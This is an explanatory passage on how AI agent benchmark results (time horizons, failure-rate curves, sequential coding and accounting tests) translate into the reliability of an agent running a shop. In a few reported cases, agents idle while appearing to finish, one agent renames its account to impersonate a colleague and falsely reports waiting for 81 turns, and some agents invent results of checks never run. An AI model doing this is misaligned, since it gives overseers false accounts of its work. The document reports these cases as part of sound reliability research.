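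The shopkeeper could add "compare returns with earlier months" to the checklist. But then the shopkeeper has noticed that returns need watching, and the agent only has to make the comparison. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that precise, automatically checkable tests are possible only for problems where someone already knows what a solution looks like. Similarly, checklists mostly cover problems that their writer has met or can imagine. Adding a monthly task to revise the checklist would help, and people improve their routines in the same way.

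The review is much harder to grade as a pass or a fail. A reviewer who reports that all is well may be right or may have missed something, and it can take weeks to find out which. Without those grades, METR's method has no results to fit a curve to. An evaluator could plant problems and count how many the agent finds, but this would only measure how well it finds the kinds of problem the evaluator thought of.

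For the example shop, the division comes out roughly like this:

| Part of the role | What can go on the list | What is left over |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | A ten-minute task done 200 times, with linked messages grouped into longer tasks | Seeing that several complaints have the same cause |
| Medium tasks | A one-hour task done 20 times | Deciding which supplier's account can't wait |
| Accounts and buying plan | One ten-hour task, or two shorter ones if only the totals matter | Changing the plan when sales shift in the middle of the month |
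| Upkeep | A 15-minute review done 30 times | Problems that aren't on the checklist, and knowing when to do nothing |

The right-hand column lists no hours because most of these things happen while someone is doing something else. A person who answers the complaints may notice when a third one is about the same zip. If the shop gives each message to a separate run of an agent, no run receives all three, so dividing the work makes comparing complaints a separate job, which the owner never had to think about before.

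### Working for a set time

Holding a role also means being responsible for a stretch of time, even when no tasks are left. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested part of this by asking agents to work for a set duration. The study used 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including exam questions, coding, computer use and research, and removed their time limits. Each agent was told to work for the full duration, given in minutes or hours, and to complete the task as well as possible. It did every task three times from scratch, with a different duration each time. Each duration was typically four times the previous one, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and the longest was 60 hours. The agents could check the time and stop early, and a timer they couldn't see recorded how long they took.

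| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which runs missed it | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was told to work. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after about 30% of the requested time. It responded much more to the requested time on open-ended work, where there was always something left to improve. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also ran Astra and Fable 5.1 in each other's agent software on a subset of the tasks. The gap between the two models remained, so it comes mainly from the models themselves.

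Runs that finished on time hadn't always worked until the end. Among 158 Astra runs with transcripts clear enough to classify, 14 (9%) explicitly slept after appearing to finish, and 74 (47%) went back over earlier work. For nearly two thirds of the tasks, the score was the same with the longest requested time as with the shortest, and it rose for only about a quarter.

An agent that finishes an exam question and sleeps through the remaining time ignores its instruction, but probably does little harm because nothing new will happen. An agent running a shop should often sleep, for example at three in the morning when it has enough stock and no messages to answer. It matters much more whether the agent looks for new problems when it wakes up, which AgentTime doesn't test. The results do show that an agent can be good at completing tasks but bad at managing its time, so a long time horizon is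 no evidence that it will stay at work until Friday if asked.

An employer can get around poor timekeeping by having an ordinary scheduling program start the agent at eight every morning. The agent then doesn't need any sense of how long it has been on duty. But on each new run, the agent has to rely on its records to learn what happened the day before, so this works only if it keeps them well.

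## Calculating a role's success from its tasks

With a list of tasks and a success rate for each, an employer can estimate how often a whole month goes well. The simplest calculation counts the month as a success only if every task succeeds, and treats each failure as having no bearing on any other. The chance of a faultless month is then

$$P = \prod_i p_i^{\,n_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tasks of one kind and $p_i$ is the agent's chance of success on each. For the example shop, take the 27-hour horizon at face value and use the logistic curve with an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours. The 200 short tasks, 20 medium tasks and one long task give

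$$0.98766^{200} \times 0.9448^{20} \times 0.702 \approx 0.083 \times 0.32 \times 0.70 \approx 0.019$$

That is about 2%, or one faultless month every four and a half years. The easiest tasks lower the chance of success the most. The agent has a 70% chance of getting the accounts and buying plan right, but only an 8% chance of completing all 200 ten-minute tasks without a failure.

The expected number of failures is much less alarming. It is the sum of $n_i(1-p_i)$, which comes to 2.5 short tasks, 1.1 medium ones and 0.3 of a long one, or 3.9 a month. On average, the agent gets about 217 of its 221 tasks right. Unlike the 2%, the 3.9 doesn't depend on failures being independent, because expected values add up either way.

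Few people would have faultless months either. In its March sensitivity analysis, METR (2026) tried a success curve capped at 99.5%, partly because some research finds that people fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks. A shopkeeper who failed one task in 200, regardless of length, would have a faultless month about a third of the time. At one in 100, that falls to 11%, but neither figure is a reason to dismiss the shopkeeper.

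### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve than METR's. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, so the horizon becomes a half-life. Ord's rationale is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, all of which have to succeed. If an agent has a 50% chance of doing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

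With a constant failure rate, it makes no difference how someone divides the work. One 60-minute task is exactly as risky as six ten-minute tasks that must all succeed. Treating the shop's month as a single 63-hour task was a mistake under METR's definition, but here it gives the right answer:

$$2^{-63.3/27} \approx 0.20$$

So the same 27-hour horizon gives a 20% chance of a faultless month on Ord's curve and 2% on the logistic one.

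Ord's evidence came from METR's first set of results. He fitted exponential curves to the success rates of six agents, using one adjustable number per agent where METR used two. Overall, his curves fitted about as well as METR's, better for some agents and worse for others. The same choice of curve arises with *Project Euler* problems, which combine mathematics with programming. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) explains that METR's curve needs its extra steepness parameter because it does not assume strict exponential decay. A constant failure rate also implies that an 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. And if the failure rate halves every seven months, horizons at every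 success rate double every seven months, as METR had found for 50% and 80%.

This was suggestive rather than conclusive, and Ord asked for a formal statistical comparison. The people in METR's data didn't fit a constant failure rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%. Perhaps people are better at correcting their earlier mistakes. Ord also pointed out that the human curve combines people of different abilities, which would flatten it even if each person failed at a constant rate.

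### Why the curves differ tenfold

The two curves agree at 27 hours, but none of the shop's tasks takes 27 hours.

| Task | Failure rate, logistic curve | Failure rate, constant-rate curve | Failures a month, logistic | Failures a month, constant-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (200 a month) | 1.2% | 0.43% | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Medium (20 a month) | 5.5% | 2.5% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Long (1 a month) | 30% | 23% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
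| All | | | 3.9 | 1.6 |

Cutting a short task to a tenth of its length cuts its risk of failure to about a tenth on Ord's curve, but only to about a seventh on this logistic curve. Ten minutes is 162 times shorter than 27 hours, so for a ten-minute task the logistic curve gives nearly three times the risk that Ord's does. Over 200 short tasks, the chance of no failures is therefore 43% on Ord's curve and 8% on the logistic curve. The medium and long tasks account for the rest of the tenfold gap.

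On the logistic curve, ten one-hour tasks have a 57% chance of all succeeding, but a single ten-hour task has a 70% chance. The two figures would match if the ten-hour task consisted of ten one-hour tasks that all had to succeed, each with the same success rate as a separate one-hour task. Either agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, or some tasks are riskier per minute than others.

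In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, adopted the first explanation. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

If $k$ is 1, this is the half-life formula. If $k$ is below 1, the failure rate declines during the task. The estimates for agents clustered around 0.6, and every one was significantly below 1, which persuaded Ord to give up the constant failure rate. The estimate for people was about 0.37. For the same 50% horizon, a lower $k$ means more success on very long tasks and less on very short ones, so it is worse for a shop with 200 short tasks a month.

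Here are four curves for an agent with a 27-hour horizon. The last has the tenfold ratio between horizons that METR found for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Curve | 80% horizon | Chance of a faultless month | Expected failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 20% | 1.6 |
| Logistic, ratio of five | 5.4 hours | 2% | 3.9 |
| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 4.1 hours | 1 in 7,000 | 8.6 |
| Logistic, ratio of ten | 2.7 hours | 1 in 190,000 | 11.7 |

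The chance of a faultless month varies too much to base a decision on. The expected number of failures varies by a factor of about seven, which is still a wide range, but an owner can plan for somewhere between two and twelve. The data do little to narrow that range, because the Weibull curve predicted about as well as the logistic one when METR tested them on groups of tasks it had left out of the fit. For much the same reason, Ord calls horizons at 99% reliability "deeply uncertain".

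The gap is smaller if one thinks of it as time. For an even chance of a faultless month, the agent would need a 63-hour horizon on the constant-rate curve and about 210 hours on the logistic curve with a ratio of five. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues report, those are four and a half months and nearly eleven months away. (This assumes that the slope stays the same as the horizon grows, which nobody can promise.)

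The other explanation is that tasks differ in their failure rates. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's success curves cannot rule this out. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate. The long tasks that an agent completes will mostly be ones with low rates, so the combined curve falls more slowly than an exponential, and the failure rate appears to decline even though it is constant within each task. Zhao proves that any logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon could arise this way. Both logistic curves in the table meet this condition. Ord raised the same possibility in a 2025 footnote.

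Running the same task several times gives more information, because a risky task should fail repeatedly. Zhao used METR's repeated runs and found no model whose failure rate detectably declined within tasks. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the evidence pointed towards a rising rate, but in the newer data that finding disappeared for tasks with measured human times. These results rest on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm, including that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Still, they remove most of the support for the idea that agents become safer as they work. The shopkeeper should take more seriously the possibility that tasks differ, because it changes what a failure rate of 1.2% looks like in practice.

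### Failures that repeat

If tasks differ, an agent will tend to fail on the same ones each time, which fits the all-or-nothing results found by METR and by Nguyen and Fithian in repeated runs.

Zhao's model puts a number on the effect. The chance that an agent succeeds in all of $r$ attempts at a task of length $t$ is the same as its chance of succeeding once at a longer task:

$$S_r(t) = S(r^{\theta}\, t)$$

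If $\theta$ is zero, the agent either always or never succeeds at a given task, and repeating it adds no risk. Higher values mean that the outcome depends more on chance in each attempt. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's calculation that the task length at which agents have a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. That corresponds to a $\theta$ of about 0.62.

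For the shop's monthly accounts, the consequences are large:

| Accounts and buying plan | If months are independent | With $\theta = 0.62$ |
|---|---|---|
| Four good months in a row | 24% | 53% |
| Twelve good months in a row | 1.4% | 38% |
| A good month after one good month | 70% | 88% |
| A good month after one bad month | 70% | 28% |

The bottom two rows are the useful ones. Before trying the agent, the owner has only the 70% estimate from the curve. One carefully checked month raises that to 88% if the agent succeeds or lowers it to 28% if it fails, a bigger change than most corrections to the horizon would make.

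The same applies to the short tasks if their failures also cluster by kind. That is a reasonable guess, since Nguyen and Fithian treat tasks in the same family as having related difficulties. Suppose the shop's 200 short tasks come in 20 kinds of ten tasks each, the medium tasks come in two kinds of ten, and the agent can do either every task of a given kind or none of them. The expected number of failures is still 3.9 a month, but the chance of a faultless month rises from 2% to 49%. There is a 21% chance that the agent fails only at the accounts, and a 30% chance that it fails at least ten tasks every month because it cannot do one or more of these kinds.

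So an average of 3.9 failures a month may describe a shop that never has about that many. It may have none, or every exchange of a faulty item may go wrong. The owner of the second shop is worse off in the first month but has an easier problem to solve. They can take exchanges away from the agent or write better instructions for them, and the failures should mostly stop, which wouldn't work for four unrelated failures a month.

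Real work is unlikely to be this tidy. METR's repeated runs start from identical files and instructions, while October's accounts differ from September's, so results at the shop should cluster less than results in the test. *New Paper*, a summary of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), describes experiments with general-assistant tasks and simulated customer service, in which researchers ran each task five times with the instructions reworded. Agents that could solve a task often failed on another attempt, and reliability had improved only modestly over 18 months while accuracy rose substantially. Customer service is much closer to the shop's short tasks than programming is. The shop's agent will probably be unable to do some kinds of task and will occasionally fail at those it can do.

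None of these calculations includes the possibility that a failure in one task will cause failures in others, for example if the agent bases the buying plan on a wrong stock count.

### Counting faults until someone repairs them

Someone at a shop can usually correct a failure, whereas a failed test task stays failed. If the agent sends a customer the wrong size on Monday and the right one on Tuesday, it has made a mistake that month, but the shop is fine by the end of it. For an ongoing role, the number of mistakes still uncorrected matters more than whether any were made.

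In the long run, the average number of open faults is the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay open:

$$L = \lambda W$$

This is Little's law, from the mathematics of queues. It holds whether failures are independent or arrive in clusters, provided the averages are stable. The shop's 3.9 failures a month are 0.13 a day. If someone repairs each fault within a day, the average number open is 0.13, so on most days there are none. If repairs take ten days, the average is 1.3. If nobody notices the faults, they accumulate with no stable average, and after a year the shop has about 46 open.

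A small share of unnoticed faults can cause trouble. If the owner fixes 90% of faults within a day and never finds the rest, the shop will have nearly five unfixed faults at the end of the year, even though it looked in good order almost every morning.

How long a fault stays open depends on who is likely to notice it. A customer whose refund doesn't arrive will write again, but nobody writes in about an error in the buying plan. With some invented but plausible repair times, the picture looks like this:

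| Failures in | New faults a month | Time until repair | Average number open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 2.5 | 2 days | 0.2 |
| Medium tasks | 1.1 | 30 days | 1.1 |
| Accounts and buying plan | 0.3 | 180 days | 1.8 |

Short tasks produce almost two thirds of the failures but only about a twentieth of the open faults. The accounts produce one in thirteen of the failures but more than half of the open faults. An owner would work on the customer messages to reduce failures, but check the accounts to reduce open faults.

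Agents could in principle find their own mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but none of the responses fully removed the mistake. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the false assumption behind it, and soon went wrong again.

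An agent can appear to be working while an error goes uncorrected. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

These figures make agents look worse at self-correction than they are, because the sample contains only failed runs and so leaves out most runs in which agents caught their errors and recovered. An AI model also did the classification, and no human checked its consistency. But the study shows that noticing a fault and repairing it are separate abilities, and in Little's formula a fault lasts until it is repaired.

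It would help if agents could flag their doubtful answers. Princeton's tracker of agent reliability reports that recent models' confidence matches their average accuracy better than before, but that their ability to distinguish the tasks they will get right from those they won't has stagnated. An agent may correctly estimate that it gets about 99 messages in 100 right without being able to identify the wrong one. The owner then has to check them all. At two minutes each, 200 messages take 6 hours 40 minutes, or about 2.7 hours per failure found.

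Having the same agent do the checking is cheaper, but the clustering of failures limits how many faults it catches. If the agent doesn't recognise a kind of fault, it will miss it on all 30 mornings, whereas if misses were independent, the next day's review would probably catch it. A different model, a program that compares payments with orders, or a person is more likely to find what the agent missed.

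Wang and colleagues note that repairing a mistake by restoring an agent to an earlier saved state can make it repeat actions, including payments. A shop that resets its agent after a mishandled refund might pay the customer twice. In their sample, restoring the agent to its state just before the mistake would have fixed the problem in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in the plan or the instructions, which the agent would have followed again.

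### What a failure costs

A clumsy product page and a disastrous one can get the same pass-or-fail score, but the disastrous one costs the shop more. Suppose a failed short task costs $10, a failed medium task $50, and a failed set of accounts $1,000. The expected monthly losses are then about $25, $55 and $300. Almost 80% of the total comes from the accounts, which the agent attempts only once a month.

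Averages like these are sensitive to rare events. Suppose one short failure in a hundred costs $20,000, because the agent offers a full refund to the whole mailing list instead of one customer. This would happen about once every three and a half years, so a one-month trial would almost certainly miss it. Yet it would add about $490 to the average monthly loss, more than all the other failures together. A spending limit that needs the owner's approval would prevent most of this loss without making the agent more accurate.

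Failures also take up the owner's time, which may not fall in proportion to their number. In its January note, METR warns that an agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. On the logistic curve with a ratio of five, doubling the horizon from 27 to 54 hours would cut the shop's failures from 3.9 to 2.2 a month. If each remaining failure took about 1.8 times as long to sort out, the owner would save no time.

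The expected monthly cost of failures in the assigned work can be written as

$$C = \sum_i n_i\,(1-p_i)\,(c_i + d_i w_i)$$

where $c_i$ is the immediate cost of a failure, $d_i$ is the further cost for each day it stays open, and $w_i$ is the number of days until someone repairs it. The task list gives $n_i$. A time horizon, together with a slope, gives a rough value for $p_i$. The other three have to come from the shop, because they depend on its customers, its records and who is checking.

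For many roles, how long failures go unrepaired will matter more than which curve is used. The predicted number of failures varies by a factor of about seven across the four curves. At 3.9 failures a month, a shop that repairs each one in a day has an average of 0.13 unrepaired failures at any time. A shop that repairs none has an average of 23 over its first year, about 180 times as many.

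## Testing the same work in isolation and in sequence

None of the calculations for the example shop allowed for one failure causing another. The 70% chance of success that the curve gives for the accounts assumes correct starting files, but an agent that enters a supplier's invoice twice in March starts April with a wrong balance. Researchers can measure this effect by giving agents the same tasks both separately, each from a correct starting point, and in sequence, each from the agent's own earlier work. Most of these experiments use software, because public projects keep every old version of their code and automatic tests can check each new one.

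### What a fair comparison needs

An agent may do worse on its twelfth task than on its first because its earlier work left errors in the files. Its context, the text the model reads before each step, may also contain its earlier mistakes, which could lead it to make more even when the files are correct. Or the work may have grown, with more files to search and more old features to keep working. Clearing the context takes almost no effort, but somebody has to repair errors in the files, and neither helps much if the work has become too big for the agent to handle.

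Researchers often conflate the length of a task, the amount of text a model can read at once and the persistence of information between sessions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of agents that do long tasks, points out that all three vary independently. A model that can read only a little text at once can still do a long task if software summarises the work as it goes, and a model that can read a great deal at once may still start every session with no memory of the last.

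A good control gives the agent the twelfth task in a version of the project where the first eleven were done correctly. That version has grown as well, so any difference between the results there and in the agent's own version comes from the agent's earlier work. Comparing the twelfth task with the first doesn't show this, because the twelfth may be harder. To separate errors in the files from errors in the context, an experimenter would need four conditions, pairing correct or inherited files with a fresh or continuing context. None of the experiments below tests all four on the same tasks.

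### The same milestones from clean and inherited code

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as *EvoClaw*, has the best clean-state control. It groups the changes between two releases of each of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones. A typical milestone might upgrade the library that connects a program to its database, and the average milestone changes 27 files. In the continuous condition, an agent works through a project's 9 to 23 milestones, building on its own earlier code, and receives each milestone only after submitting the ones it depends on. In the independent condition, the agent starts every milestone from a correct reference version of the code.

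The score for a milestone combines recall, the share of required new tests that pass, with precision, which falls when the agent breaks tests that used to pass:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{F+1}{F+B+1}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

$F$ is the number of new tests the agent's code passes, and $B$ is the number of old tests it breaks. Deng and colleagues tested 12 models in 15 combinations of model and agent software. Frontier models scored over 80% on independent milestones, but the best continuous score was 38%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The gap was largest on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% independently and 21.1% continuously. In the continuous condition, no agent passed every test on more than about 13% of milestones.

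An agent can score 38% while most of the software still works. An average milestone has 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that passes all the new tests but breaks 100 old ones, or 1.6% of them, scores 26%. This scoring is harsh, though perhaps not too harsh for a shop, where a broken checkout page matters more than a hundred working product pages.

The gap widened as the projects went on. The cumulative score rose almost in a straight line in the independent condition, where agents did about as well on late milestones as on early ones, but levelled off in the continuous condition. This is good evidence that the late milestones were not harder and that the projects had not grown too large for the agents, since either problem would have lowered scores in both conditions.

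Deng and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to old features breaking. Recall kept contributing steadily through the sequence, while precision stopped improving. For Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's agent software, recall averaged 56% and precision 38%. But the model must also have done worse on new features, because an average score above 80% requires a recall of at least 67% under the formula.

They also followed each test that Opus 4.6 broke through the later milestones until the agent repaired it or the run ended. Inherited failures made up a growing share of the total in the later stages. As in Little's law, a fault counts for as long as it stays open. Part of the fall from over 80% to 38% therefore comes from old mistakes that the agent hadn't fixed, so the fall doesn't mean that agents make new mistakes two or three times as often on their own code.

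The independent scores are high partly because of how the benchmark was made. Annotators had strong agents attempt each milestone in isolation, then revised the written requirements until those agents typically scored 80% to 90%. They also ran whole sequences to look for missing requirements, and their second round of revisions moved scores by at most two points, so the revisions are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points. A bigger limitation is that the experiment can't separate the effect of inherited code from that of inherited context, because agents in the continuous condition kept one context for the whole project, with older parts condensed into summaries.

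### Past mistakes in the context

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied the context separately, using a task that is easy at every step. The model gets a list that assigns a number to each of many five-letter words. Each turn, it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number correctly, even if the total was already wrong.

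If the failure rate were constant, as in Ord's half-life formula, a model with 99% accuracy per step would have a 50% horizon of 69 steps. Qwen3-32B, an open model tested without writing out its reasoning, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 steps. Its accuracy on individual turns got worse as the conversation continued.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models did worse than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, which suggests that the length of the context itself lowers accuracy. Their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost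 perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were correct, but they also got worse when some were wrong. A plausible explanation is that language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another one.

Reasoning before answering removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models that didn't reason, deleting older turns helped, and telling them to check their own answers helped only partly. Frontier agents now reason before they act, so self-conditioning is probably not the main cause of the gap in SWE-Milestone.

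This is still an inference from a very simple task. The reasoning models did not refer back to their previous answers, which was safe because the conversation still contained all the words needed to work out the total. A shop's agent cannot ignore its earlier answers, because some are promises to customers. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in three more realistic tests of agents.

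### Sequences without a clean start

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) removes the conversation history but keeps the inherited code. Agents write a program from scratch and then extend it over a series of checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. At each checkpoint, the agent starts with a fresh context and gets only the new requirements and its own files. One problem first asks for a tool that searches Python code, then requires support for two more programming languages, and eventually for six in total. An agent that builds the first version around Python alone has to rewrite much of it later.

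Of 15 models, GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. No model passed every checkpoint in any problem. Leaving out the tests carried over from earlier checkpoints raises GPT-5.5's figure to 28.1%. Orlanski and colleagues call this the isolated score, but the agent is still working on its own earlier code, so the score is not a clean-state control. The difference between the two scores means that in nearly half of the cases where GPT-5.5 met all the new requirements, it failed at least one of the earlier tests.

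Across the models, the share of checkpoints that passed their core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. The models didn't start each checkpoint from a correct version of the code, so nobody can tell how much of these changes came from inherited code and how much from harder requirements. The code did deteriorate. In one run, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240. Complexity became more concentrated in a few overgrown functions in 77% of runs, compared with 53% of 473 human projects, though this comparison is rough because the human developers weren't meeting the same requirements.

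*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing projects. Each of its 100 tasks gives agents up to 20 rounds to bring an old version of a project up to a later one. The two versions are on average 233 days of real development apart. In each round, one agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another carries them out. Most of the 20 models broke at least one working test in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the tasks.

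For 12 of the 20 models, breakages became more frequent in later rounds. That is weak evidence of a trend, since a fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues also suggest that agents deal with the easy requirements first, which would make later rounds riskier even if the starting code were perfect.

AccountingBench, by the research group Penrose, is the closest match to the shop's monthly accounts. Penrose gave models a year of real financial records from a software company and compared their monthly accounts with a human accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but later differed by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Models sometimes recorded transactions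 before they understood the source data, then struggled to correct the entries.

Balances carry forward, so even a constant rate of uncorrected errors could make the models' balances drift further from the accountant's every month. A clean-state control would have given the models the accountant's books up to November and asked them to close December. The models date from 2025, but newer ones also have trouble with standalone accounting tasks. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports that the best model met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average, and that no model passed more than 2.6% of tasks in all eight of its attempts. A model could therefore get December wrong even if its November accounts were correct.

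| Experiment | What carries over | Clean-state control | Result from a correct start | Result in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Milestone | Code and a condensed context | Yes | Over 80% | 38% at best |
| Sinha and colleagues | Earlier answers in the context | Yes, for the context | Near-perfect at turn 100 for the largest models | Worse as more earlier answers are wrong |
| SlopCodeBench | Code only | No | Not measured | 14.8% of checkpoints at best |
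| SWE-CI | Code | No | Not measured | Most models break something in over 75% of tasks |
| AccountingBench | The books | No | Within 1%, first month only | Over 15% out in later months |

### Where errors enter a long run

The scores don't show when the damaging mistakes happen, so a study of 95 failed runs by Wang and colleagues is useful here, although their agents were mostly researching the answer to a single question rather than doing a series of tasks. In the 88 runs that allowed the comparison, the error that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the failure typically became visible after another two thirds of the run.

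The early figure is partly a matter of definition, because Wang and colleagues recorded the earliest fault that contributed to each failure, and about a third of the runs had a second, independent one. But in 37 of those 88 runs, the error they identified came before the step human annotators had marked as decisive. Usually a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and at the decisive step an agent just acted on it. In 42% of all failed runs, the original error was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In another 26%, an agent had made something up, such as the result of a check it never ran.

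For the shop, this makes a check more useful at the start of the buying plan than on the finished order. If the agent assumes in the first hour that lamp sales fell because customers lost interest, it can do the rest of the plan carefully and still get it wrong. In about a third of the failed runs, the record already contained evidence against the error when the agent made it, so a check at that point could have caught it.

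Wang and colleagues judged that an independent checker reading the evidence the agent had ignored could have caught the problem in 74% of runs, and that checking the agent's beliefs against the state of the files or websites could have caught it in 43%. The remedy they most often considered the most direct was to require a source for every stored fact. They based these figures on reading the records and did not rerun any agent with the checks in place.

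### What narrows the gap

Newer models usually do better in sequence. In SWE-Milestone, the continuous score rose from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 30% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 26% to 36% for the corresponding Opus models. In SWE-CI, every company's newer models beat its older ones. Progress was less regular in SlopCodeBench, where Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 passed 9.2%, 9.7% and 8.2% of checkpoints. None of these experiments includes GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. Higher scores in sequence don't show that the gap between isolated and sequential work has narrowed, since newer models may also do better on the isolated tasks.

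Extra working time helped less. In SWE-Milestone, GPT-5.3-Codex ran more than twice as long in software that let it keep retrying, but scored slightly lower.

A fresh context protects against self-conditioning, but the agents in SlopCodeBench started every checkpoint with one and their code still got worse. Clearing the context also discards what an agent has learned about the codebase. For much of the first half of a SWE-Milestone project, that knowledge let agents use up to about a sixth fewer steps than when they did the same milestones independently. Later they needed more steps, mainly to deal with accumulated errors.

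Written notes might keep that knowledge without keeping the whole conversation. None of these experiments compares agents with and without notes, so the value of notes here is unknown. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), which discusses how to test agents that learn from experience, points out that if an experimenter resets the agent before each problem, better code at the end doesn't show that the agent itself has learned anything. One benchmark it describes, GDPevo, spreads pieces of business rules over a series of tasks and then tests whether the agent can combine them in new cases. Tests like this are needed to measure the benefits of inherited state.

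Instructions to write better code made the code much better at the start but did little to slow its decline. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, the share of complexity in overgrown functions fell from 49% to 21%. But the code still deteriorated from checkpoint to checkpoint, and the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Asking for a written plan first had a similar effect.

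Regular checking looks more promising. In SWE-Milestone, agents that tested a moderate amount did best, and agents that kept editing the same files without running tests did worst. This is only a correlation, and stronger models may have better habits. Checking also isn't enough if the agent can't fix the problems it finds. Agents in SWE-CI got a new list of failing tests every round, yet most models met all the requirements in fewer than half of the tasks.

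The independent condition in SWE-Milestone can be read as a perfect audit, in which someone corrects the whole project after every milestone. Agents score over 80% in this condition. Auditing a shop this way would be expensive, because the auditor has to produce correct work, but an owner could do it once a quarter instead of after every task.

### From an isolated rate to a sequence

A simple model shows what an isolated test leaves out. Let $a$ be the agent's chance of getting a month's accounts right when it starts from correct books, and $b$ its chance when the previous month's were wrong. If $P_n$ is the chance that month $n$ is right, then

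$$P_{n+1} = a\,P_n + b\,(1-P_n)$$

An isolated test measures $a$, which is 70% for the example shop. It gives no information about $b$, which depends on whether the agent notices and repairs what it has inherited. For three invented values of $b$, the results are:

| Chance of a good month after a bad one ($b$) | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, so inherited errors do no harm | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
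| 20% | 70% | 55% | 41% | 40% |
| 0%, so the agent never recovers | 70% | 49% | 12% | 1.4% |

With $b$ at 20%, the agent gets an average of 5.4 months right in a year. That rises to 6.9 if an accountant corrects the books every three months, and to 8.4 if the accountant corrects them monthly. Improving $b$ could therefore help the owner as much as a longer horizon would, even though it would not change the agent's score on separate tasks.

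A run of bad months may come from inherited errors or from the agent's inability to do the accounts in the first place. Even with no inherited errors, the earlier calculation with repeated failures gave only a 28% chance of a good month after a bad one, because a failure suggests that the agent can't do the work. The owner can distinguish the two causes by having someone correct the books after a bad month and then letting the agent try the next one. If it succeeds, the old errors were probably the problem, and regular corrections should help. If it fails again, it probably can't do the task, and the owner should give the accounts to someone else.

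## Correcting for messy work without a clear success signal

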